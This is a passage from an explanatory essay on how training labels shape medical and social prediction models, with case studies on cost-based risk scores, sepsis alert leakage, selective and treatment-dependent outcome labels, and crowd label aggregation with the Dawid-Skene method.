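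All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers, such as transport and time off work, that are more common among poorer patients. They also discuss discrimination by doctors and Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. A year's spending depends on many decisions by patients and doctors, and on prices that others set.

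The researchers found the fault only when they compared the program's scores with patients' health, which was not its training label. Testing how accurately the program predicted costs could not have exposed the fault, because a more accurate model would have matched costs more closely and kept the gap in illness. The Society of Actuaries had used this kind of test to compare ten widely used programs, including this one.

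The researchers ran a simulation to show how much the gap mattered. They swapped a white patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation only replaced white patients with Black patients and did not move up sicker white patients who were below the cutoff, so the 46.5% figure does not estimate the share that a program trained on health would select. A second experiment better shows the effect of changing the label. The researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, with the same method and inputs, and varied only the label: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that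 flared up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

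The model trained on chronic conditions selected almost twice as large a share of Black patients as the model trained on total costs. A buyer who looked only at the first three columns of results might miss how much the choice of label mattered, because each model did best on its own label but also fairly well on the other two.

Doctors corrected only a little of this when they decided whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

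The researchers sent their results to the program's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

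### Judgments in the better label

The cost label was defensible because one aim of the programme was to save money, and patients who will cost the most might also benefit the most. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes don't reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent the sudden crises that put people in hospital, while spending more on services such as primary care and help at home. This evidence supports using avoidable costs or chronic conditions as the label instead of total costs.

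Both alternatives still depend on judgment. A count of chronic conditions includes only diseases that a doctor has diagnosed. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, as Philip and Ozkaya found for strokes, the count makes these patients look healthier than they are. The true gap in illness at equal scores could then be larger than one condition. Laboratory results partly avoid this problem because coding doesn't affect a blood sugar level, but someone must still have ordered the test.

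A simple count of conditions also gives each one the same weight, so an underactive thyroid adds as much as kidney failure. Doctors know how much each disease shortens life, but comparing a shorter life with years of pain or depression requires a value judgment. Using avoidable costs as the label also involves a value judgment, because a patient who suffers at home without going to an emergency department adds nothing to the total.

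The sickest patients may not be the ones extra nurses can help most. Health systems assume they are, because need is easier to predict than benefit. Suppose a nursing programme would prevent two hospital stays a year for a patient with three conditions, but none for a patient with eight who is close to death. A model trained to predict need would rank the dying patient first, while one trained to predict benefit would rank the other first. Better records could show how much each patient would benefit, but a hospital would still have to decide whether benefit or need should count for more.

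The chronic-conditions label better fits a programme meant to help sick people. The manufacturer could use it without asking any doctor to label a patient, which supports "no expert labels" in a narrow sense. But Obermeyer and colleagues write that making new labels "requires deep understanding of the domain". Here, that included knowing what the programme did for patients and why spending differed between groups with similar illnesses. The cost label shows the risk of choosing the most convenient number without this knowledge.

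### Sepsis and the doctor's own suspicion

A label can also depend on the judgment that a model is supposed to improve. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns of sepsis before doctors would notice it.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its training data came from patients whose hospitals had billed for sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh objects that hospitals and departments bill differently. The developers also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. According to Singh, the model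 therefore learned to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". Patients whose sepsis nobody recognized were labeled as not having it.

Clinicians' suspicion also reached the model through its inputs, which included antibiotics. Researchers call this label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 3:00. If the model raises its score at 2:30, it predicts the label half an hour early, but the doctor already suspected sepsis.

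Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance came from such late predictions. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score within a certain period. Like the hospital, they counted a score of 6 or more out of 100 as an alert. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

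| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases that triggered an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. In about 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The order for a blood culture mattered most, and excluding only the predictions made after it reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53.

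A model also has less information earlier in a stay, so leakage does not explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the drop may therefore come from the earlier timing, and the rest is consistent with Epic's model relying on clinicians' behaviour. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that some of the Epic model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

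Epic answered that other organizations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients. In one study, the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. But in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn that the study identified patients by billing code, and that staff who were more alert to sepsis may have found milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients with a sepsis code die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then find 50 milder cases and two of those patients die, the rate falls to about 15%, although nobody's chance of survival has changed.

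The choice of label may also explain some of the disagreement about the model's accuracy. Outside tests of the first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Dutta and colleagues report that a study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes found an AUC of 0.83. Epic had trained the model on the same kind of label. The studies also covered different hospitals, so the label is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference.

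### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. It replaces the billing-based label with one based on Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Its correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that Epic fixed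 much of the timing problem. False alarms are still common, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the old version in August 2025, so many patients don't benefit from the change yet.

A second test supports a similar conclusion, but less strongly. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version on 198,494 visits in a Massachusetts health system without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they removed predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. However, the study counted Sepsis-3 as starting at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so removing later predictions should change very little. Removing predictions made after the first lactate order is a more informative test, and it reduced the AUC to 0.75. That drop may partly reflect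 a different mix of patients, since another measure, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common, went up.

In the same study, both the number of sepsis cases and the model's AUC depended on the definition. Sepsis-3 identified 5,832 cases, the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' treatment of sepsis identified 2,366, and one for public health surveillance identified 3,881. The model's AUC was 0.94 on the Medicare definition and 0.85 on the surveillance one. A hospital cannot choose among the definitions by picking the one with the highest AUC, because they serve different purposes and count different patients.

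Sepsis-3 also relies on clinicians suspecting an infection. Research databases don't record what a doctor suspects, so both studies counted an infection as suspected if the patient had a culture and received antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves out anyone whose sepsis was never treated. In reply to earlier criticism, Epic had told TechTarget that the model's purpose was to find patients who are harder to recognize and "otherwise might have been missed". If the model flags such a patient but staff ignore the alert and never treat the infection, the test counts a correct warning as a false alarm.

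Clinicians who act on an alert can cause the opposite error. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who has organ damage from another cause. The patient now meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues warn that this could have inflated their results, because their hospitals were already using the alerts. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The Massachusetts test avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

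The timing of the label is also open to doubt. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. Their choices averaged 7.0 hours before the start of sepsis under Sepsis-3. A model that gives a three-hour warning by that definition could therefore alert clinicians four hours after these clinicians would want to start treatment. They may have acted sooner on paper than they would on a busy ward, where most patients with a fever don't have sepsis. Even so, how early to treat depends on how a clinician weighs a delay for a septic patient against unnecessary antibiotics for someone else. Sepsis-3 doesn't take that trade-off into account when it sets the start of sepsis, and a model trained on it learns to predict that time.

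## Labels from what later happened to people

The definition of sepsis behind Epic's second model still depends on a clinician suspecting an infection. Developers who want to keep clinicians' opinions out of the label can use later events, such as a death, a blocked artery or the pain a patient reports. These labels avoid some of the faults of expert labels, but they also depend on people's decisions about whom to test, whom to treat and what to record.

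### The case against copying experts

Obermeyer and Mullainathan, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, ask how to get AI to "learn from nature, not humans". They cite Gulshan and colleagues' retinal network as an example of the usual method, which treats doctors' readings as the truth. In their view, a network trained this way automates human judgment, including its biases and errors, and hospitals then repeat those errors on a larger scale.

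Experts' independent mistakes largely cancel out over many examples, so the argument against expert labels is strongest for errors that experts share. Allegretto (2023), in *SIIM*, reports a talk to imaging specialists in which Obermeyer named two problems with expert labels: human bias and gaps in medical knowledge. The gaps are harder to fix, because no panel can label a sign of disease that nobody has discovered. Testing a model against expert labels also penalizes it for correctly spotting something the experts missed. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* objects that this makes clinicians' current performance the upper limit. It recommends predicting deaths or patients' own reports of pain where possible.

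Obermeyer's *Where machine learning fits into health and economics* describes a model that found something new. Hundreds of thousands of Americans die suddenly each year when their hearts stop. An implanted defibrillator can prevent such deaths, but doctors are bad at choosing who should get one. Obermeyer's team trained a model on 401,765 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and took the labels from death certificates. Doctors had not suspected the risk in most of the patients the model identified as high-risk. The researchers then altered ECGs step by step to raise the predicted risk, and noticed that part of the heartbeat's main wave became slurred. Measurements of this feature also predicted sudden death in Sweden, Taiwan and California.

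Cardiologists could hardly have labelled ECGs for a sign they weren't looking for. Recording a death is easy, but the label still depends on one human judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a heart problem caused the death.

### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

A 2021 study of knee X-rays that Obermeyer co-led applied the same idea to pain. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade for arthritis. Stress and other factors outside the knee could explain the difference. The standard grading scale might also miss damage that causes pain in other people, because researchers developed it decades ago in white British populations.

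The study covered 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. They answered questions about pain during everyday movements, such as straightening the knee, and their answers gave each knee a score from 0 (worst) to 100. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,877 of the participants to predict this score from the X-ray, and tested it on the other 1,295.

Allegretto reports that radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's predictions instead reduced it to 6.1 points.

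A network could get this result by recognizing a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. But its predictions were still closely related to pain after the researchers accounted for race, income and education. The choice of patients also mattered. When the researchers left all Black patients out of the training data, the network explained only about half as much of the gap.

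This is good evidence that radiologists' grades miss something in the knee that causes pain. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result by saying that the model eliminated racial disparities in the assessment of X-rays, because it left more than half of the racial gap in pain unexplained. The model also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades. If surgeons used its predictions to decide who could have a knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether surgery would help these additional patients.

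This label replaced the radiologist's judgment with the patient's. That brought it closer to what it was meant to measure, since nobody knows better than the patient how much a knee hurts. But two people with equally painful knees may describe them differently, and someone on strong painkillers may report little pain. The questionnaire's designers decided which movements to ask about and how to combine the answers, and the researchers chose to predict pain rather than, for example, the ability to work. The researchers also used radiologists' judgments, training the network to predict their grades and 18 of their other measurements to guide it toward medically meaningful features.

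### People who have no outcome

Many outcomes are observed only for people whom someone chose to test, treat or release. Researchers call these selective labels. Knee pain is different because a patient can report it whatever the doctor decides.

In their study of heart attack testing, Mullainathan and Obermeyer had test results only for the patients doctors had chosen to test. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries of the heart, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke, so doctors test only a small minority of emergency patients. They trained a model on the tested patients from a hospital with 246,265 emergency visits. Among patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1.6% of tests led doctors to find and treat a blockage. In the highest-risk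 group, 52% did, yet doctors had left 45% of that group untested.

The doctors may have made mistakes, or they may have seen something that the model's data did not include. Suppose 200 patients have identical records. Forty look pale and sweaty, so doctors test them and find blockages in 20. The other 160 look well and go home, though eight have a blockage. A model trained on the test results will give all 200 patients a risk of 50%. The true risk is 14% for the whole group and 5% for the patients who went home.

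Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs of this problem in their own data. Their main model did not use ECGs, which were available for only some patients. When they added the ECGs for those patients, the predicted risk fell for everyone in the highest-risk untested group. They therefore checked what later happened to untested patients rather than treating the model's predictions as the truth. Within 30 days, 15.6% of those at highest predicted risk died or had a serious heart problem, far above the 2% at which clinical guidelines call for testing. Doctors had missed some patients who needed a test, although these later events could not show what the test would have found in each one.

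*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines how badly outcome labels can mislead a model. The researchers trained three ECG networks on patients who had undergone catheterization, using whether doctors had then reopened or bypassed an artery as the label. Among catheterized patients, the networks had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied them to 65,854 emergency visits without such testing, using serious heart problems within 30 days as the outcome. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have a lower risk.

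An invented example shows how this can happen. An ECG reveals some heart disease but not all of it. Doctors test 90% of both ill and healthy patients with abnormal ECGs. If the ECG is normal, they test only patients who have other worrying signs. They therefore test 90 of the 100 ill patients with normal ECGs, but only 45 of the 900 healthy ones.

| ECG | Patients | Patients with heart disease | Patients tested | Disease among the tested | Disease among the untested |
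|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 135 | 67% | 1% |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 900 | 40% | 40% |

A model trained on the tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of higher risk than an abnormal one. Every label is correct, and adding more tested patients would not change the result.

To look for this effect, Schubert and colleagues trained separate models on different kinds of heart disease, using a Chinese dataset in which everyone had undergone catheterization. They applied these models to the same untested emergency patients. Models trained on types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG looking normal, had an AUC of 0.310.

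Selective testing may not explain all of that reversal. In unstable angina, the heart muscle gets too little blood, but blood tests show no damage to it. A model trained to identify these patients may therefore be partly learning to identify people who are not having a heart attack. Even among catheterized patients, the model's AUC for later heart problems was only 0.402. The comparison still supports the researchers' advice to choose a label that can be detected from the model's inputs, which requires a cardiologist's knowledge of which diseases show up on an ECG.

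Bail decisions raise the same problem. Judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the records show reoffending only for those released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same criminal history. Judges release 60, of whom 12 commit another offence, and keep the other 40 in jail. Had all 100 been released, the rate would have been 12% if none of those 40 offended and 52% if all of them did. The 20% rate among the released defendants may not apply to the others, because the judges may have jailed them for reasons that appeared only in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore derives ranges instead of single answers for cases in which a judge sees more than the record contains.

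Even a complete record of new offences would leave out some of a judge's aims, so a model can predict the label better than judges do without being better at their job. A judge may also care about whether the defendant will return for trial, how serious a new crime would be, and what weeks in jail would do to the defendant's job and children. A model might recommend releasing defendants who commit fewer crimes than those the judges released. This is an improvement if only the number of crimes matters, but perhaps not if more of them are violent.

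### Outcomes that the decision changed

No recorded outcome shows what jailed defendants would have done if released. In other settings, everyone has a recorded outcome, but someone's decision has changed it, which is called decision dependency.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, describe the problem with two averages. Let *X* be the recorded information about a case and *Y* the outcome that followed. *Y*(0) is the outcome if nobody intervenes, and *Y*(1) is the outcome if somebody does. Ordinary training estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the average outcome of similar cases under the decisions people made at the time. A person deciding whether to intervene usually needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the average outcome if nobody does. If people intervened in a share π of similar cases, chosen at random, then

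E[*Y* | *X*] = (1 − π) × E[*Y*(0) | *X*] + π × E[*Y*(1) | *X*].

When an intervention works well and people use it often, the recorded risk can be far below the risk without it.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, recounts a well-known example from the 1990s, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient had died. Caruana's neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another program learned readable rules from the same data, including the rule that having asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

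The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger for people with pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought the pattern was probably real and suggested two reasons. Hospitals considered patients with asthma high-risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma also probably noticed breathing problems earlier and sought help sooner. The invented figures below show how the first reason alone could produce such a rule.

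| Pneumonia patients | Deaths with ordinary care, *Y*(0) | Deaths with intensive care, *Y*(1) | Share sent to intensive care, π | Deaths in the records, *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 15% | 5% | 90% | 6% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9.4% |

For patients with asthma, the recorded death rate is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5% = 6%. A model trained on the records would rank them as being at lower risk than the others. If a hospital sent them home because of that ranking, 15% would die, even if their care at home were as good as the ordinary care in the table.

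The doctors' explanation is plausible, but it was an informed guess. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that among critically ill patients with severe sepsis, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of these patients were critically ill, so admission to intensive care cannot directly explain the difference. However, doctors may admit people with asthma when they are less ill, and sepsis is a different condition. Whatever the explanation, a hospital could not safely assume that the low death rate would continue without the extra care.

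Coston and colleagues ran a larger test with real data from more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. The label was whether the hotline received another report within six months. An investigation can lead to help for the family, which makes another report less likely. The researchers trained one model on all the calls, to estimate E[*Y* | *X*], and a second only on calls that staff had not investigated, to estimate E[*Y*(0) | *X*].

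The first model looked better when the researchers compared the scores with what actually happened. But this test counts a high score as a mistake if an investigation helped the family and nobody reported them again. When the researchers estimated what would have happened without investigations, the second model did better, and the first underestimated the risk. They also looked at cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. If staff had investigated the half of calls with the highest scores from the first model, they would have missed nearly half of these cases. With the second model's scores, they would have investigated 73% of them.

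That last comparison depends on expert judgment, because it treats the decision to place a child elsewhere as a sign of high risk. Coston and colleagues say they assume that social workers are competent at assessing risk. They therefore relied on experts to check a model that had learned from outcomes.

### What the statistical repairs assume

Statisticians have several ways to estimate outcomes that are missing or that a decision has changed. These methods don't require an expert to label each case, but they depend on assumptions about how people made the original decisions.

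Coston and colleagues restricted training to cases without an intervention. This gives the right answer under three conditions:

- **Consistency:** intervening in one case does not affect the outcome of another.
- **Exchangeability:** the record contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.
- **Positivity:** every kind of case had some chance of receiving no intervention.

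The researchers considered these conditions reasonable for the hotline, where the data included most of what staff used to decide. They acknowledged that nobody can test the second condition. In the pneumonia example, it would mean that asthma patients in ordinary care were as ill as those with the same records in intensive care. If doctors treated only the mildest cases in ordinary care, the deaths there would understate the danger, and there would be no such deaths to learn from if every asthma patient went to intensive care.

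Weighting makes the available cases resemble the whole population. If staff investigated three-quarters of a certain kind of call, each uninvestigated call of that kind counts four times. This requires a good estimate of how likely staff were to investigate. Coston and colleagues evaluated their models with a doubly robust method, which predicts an outcome for every case, then corrects these predictions using the weighted errors in the uninvestigated cases. Under standard conditions, the method works if either the model of the decision or the model of the outcome is right. It doesn't correct for reasons for the decision that are missing from the record.

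Schubert and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how much it can matter when a reason for testing is missing from a model's input. Their model had an AUC of 0.378 among untested patients, both without weights and with weights based only on its input. The AUC rose to 0.638 when the weights reflected the true chance of being tested, which also depended on clinical signs missing from the input. Those chances are known in a simulation, but hospital records may not contain enough information to estimate them.

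A natural experiment can measure the effect of testing without a record of every reason doctors had for ordering a test. Some emergency shifts have staff who test more patients for heart attacks, and a patient's time of arrival determines which staff they see. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this variation to compare patients who came at similar hours and on similar days. On average, arriving during a shift that tested more made no significant difference to patients' health. But among patients with a high predicted risk, those who came during the highest-testing shifts were 32% less likely to die in the following year, a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

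This result is evidence that the model found patients who needed testing. That inference depends on two assumptions, that patients are equally ill across shifts and that testing is the only difference between shifts that affects survival. Patients' recorded characteristics were largely balanced, which supports the first assumption. The second would fail if staff who test more also give better care in other ways. A natural experiment measures an average effect, not a label for each patient, so it is more useful for checking a model than for training one.

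Sometimes none of these methods can supply the missing outcomes. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient whom they don't expect to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody finds out whether the doctors were right. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or a complication such as organ failure had made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. If developers label all such patients "no recovery", a model will largely learn to predict when doctors stop treatment.

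Shen and colleagues instead used experts' estimates, which were the best labels available for more than half of the patients. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these cases and judged how likely the patient would have been to wake up and leave hospital alive if life support had continued. The researchers treated these estimates as beliefs, not facts. Some models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave quite different probabilities for the others. When the researchers made their own model agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate for patients with known outcomes. They think developers must choose how to balance the two according to the harm each kind of error does.

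### Which outcome should count

Even a hospital that knew exactly what would happen to every patient under every treatment would have to decide which outcome to predict. The four invented patients below could all use an extra nurse's help.

| Patient | Chance of dying within a year | Pain, from 0 to 10 | Daily tasks that need help | Cost of care next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with advanced heart failure | 40% | 3 | 2 | $30,000 |
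| Woman with severe knee arthritis | 2% | 9 | 1 | $8,000 |
| Man paralysed by a stroke | 10% | 2 | 5 | $25,000 |
| Woman with a rare blood disorder | 1% | 4 | 0 | $300,000 |

A different patient ranks first in each column. A model could predict all four columns perfectly, including spending, the label that misled the commercial health program. More data would not show which column to use, because the columns are factually consistent with one another. Obermeyer's argument against expert labels leaves this choice open. In the talk that Allegretto reported, Obermeyer told developers to start with the right question instead of the data they happen to have.

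Tal uses "target specification bias" for a mismatch between what the labels record and what decision makers want to predict. It can exist even when the labels are accurate and seem to measure the right thing. In the pneumonia project, the deaths were counted correctly, but doctors wanted to know who would be most likely to die if every patient received the same care, and the records came from a hospital that gave different patients different care. More records from that hospital would reflect the same differences in care.

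Tal compares this with the measurement of time. Physicists define the second using a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, which no laboratory can produce. They use theory and further experiments to estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal. A medical model also needs an ideal target, which someone has to specify. Even if the target is "the same care for everyone", deciding which comparisons are useful takes clinical knowledge. Tal points out that it would make little sense to plan treatment for children with asthma around the diagnosis they would have received as adults.

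The comparison with clocks works less well when people want different things. Physicists share one definition of the second, but patients, doctors, hospital managers and insurers may disagree about what a medical model should predict. Tal recommends consulting all of them.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) studies labels whose relationship to the target differs between groups, as the relationship between spending and illness did for Black and white patients. Checking a model against a second label can expose this bias, but only if the second label does not share it. Nobody can observe the target directly, so the method relies on assumptions about how each label came about, and it takes the target itself as given.

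Even the outcomes that *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends, deaths and patients' reports of pain, can favour different treatments. A knee replacement carries a small risk of death and may bring years with less pain. A hospital that judged the operation only by survival over the next month would seldom perform it, while one that judged it only by pain would perform it often. A surgeon can estimate both effects for a particular patient, but how much risk the relief is worth depends on what matters to that patient.

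## Labels from crowds, and the question the crowd was asked

Some labels, such as whether a comment is offensive or a skirt is too short for school, can't be checked against a later outcome, so developers ask people to judge. They often ask many people without special training, through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do short tasks for small payments.

### From many votes to one label

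The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote. It works well when each rater is right more often than not and the raters' mistakes are independent, but it makes the labels worse when most raters get a certain kind of item wrong.

| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

A majority vote also counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to reliable raters, even if nobody knows the right answers. It describes each rater with a table called a confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each possible answer for each true answer. For a yes-or-no question, this comes down to how often the rater says yes when the truth is yes, and how often when the truth is no. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling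 and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes how the method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the raters. In practice, it can run as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at every answer.
2. Compare each rater's votes with the current answers to estimate that rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate how likely each answer is.
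4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For a yes-or-no question, step 3 uses the formula

odds of yes = (share of yes items / share of no items) × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ,

where each *L* is the chance that a rater would cast this vote if the truth were yes, divided by the chance if it were no. Suppose yes and no are equally common, two careful raters are right 95% of the time, and three careless ones are right 60% of the time. The careful raters vote yes and the careless ones vote no. Each careful vote multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19, and each careless vote divides them by 60/40, or 1.5. The odds of yes are then about 107 to one, although no won the vote by three to two. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) calls the result a weighted voting rule.

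Researchers still use the method, sometimes with language models instead of people as the raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, used it to merge the labels of two models.

### Three raters with the same misconception

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Raters who share a misconception break this assumption.

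Imagine five raters looking for collapsed lungs in 100 chest X-rays. A fold of skin can leave a line on an X-ray that looks like the edge of a collapsed lung. Raters A, B and C don't know this, but D and E do. Nobody makes any other mistakes.

| X-rays | Number | Truth | A, B and C | D and E | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skin fold | 20 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
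| Neither | 60 | No | No | No | No |

The majority vote marks 40 X-rays "yes", and half of these labels are wrong. In step 2, the method compares each rater's answers with the majority labels. A, B and C match all 100. D and E seem to have missed 20 of 40 collapsed lungs, so the method estimates that they detect a collapsed lung only half the time.

In step 3, the method recalculates the odds that each skin fold is a collapsed lung. Programs usually keep the estimates a little short of certainty, so suppose that a perfect record is entered as 99%. Each "yes" from A, B or C then multiplies the odds by 99. Each "no" from D or E only roughly halves them, because the method estimates that these two miss half of all collapsed lungs. With 40 "yes" items to 60 "no" items, the odds that the skin fold is a collapsed lung are about 165,000 to one. The method has turned a narrow vote for the wrong answer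 into near certainty, and repeating the steps doesn't change the result. If the developers then dismissed the raters the method scored as least reliable, they would dismiss D and E, and later skin folds would be unanimously mislabeled.

The outcome depends on where the method starts, because it finds only a locally best solution, one that small changes cannot improve. Suppose a radiologist had labelled some of the X-rays in advance, with the usual share of skin folds among them. The developers could then start from the raters' true records, in which A, B and C say yes to a quarter of X-rays without a collapsed lung, and D and E are nearly perfect. With that start, the same five votes on a skin fold give odds of about 630 to one that the lung has not collapsed, and running the method does not change that answer.

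The GitHub study similarly started the method from 400 human labels. When two raters disagree, the method has little other evidence to use. Known answers help only if they include the cases that confuse the raters, so whoever chooses them must already have some idea of what those cases are.

### What a crowd can see in a medical image

These results suggest that untrained people can label medical images as well as doctors, but only if they can see the feature once shown what to look for and get each kind of image right more often than not. A high average is not enough, because a crowd whose members are right 70% of the time overall may be right only 40% of the time on subtle cases. Adding raters then improves the labels on easy images but worsens them on subtle ones.

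Doctors' votes have the same weakness. This is why the ophthalmologists in Krause and colleagues' study missed signs of eye disease. Adding more ophthalmologists with the same habits would not have helped.

Broken ribs seem better suited to crowd labeling than fluid in the lungs, because Duggan and colleagues' two panels of radiologists agreed much more closely about fractures. If specialists cannot agree on where a condition begins, a crowd can match them only by learning one panel's cutoff from that panel's examples and applying it to the remaining cases.

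### Is the feature there, or did somebody break the rule?

So far the question put to raters has stayed fixed. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) changed the question in a large experiment on enforcing rules and measured the effect on the labels.

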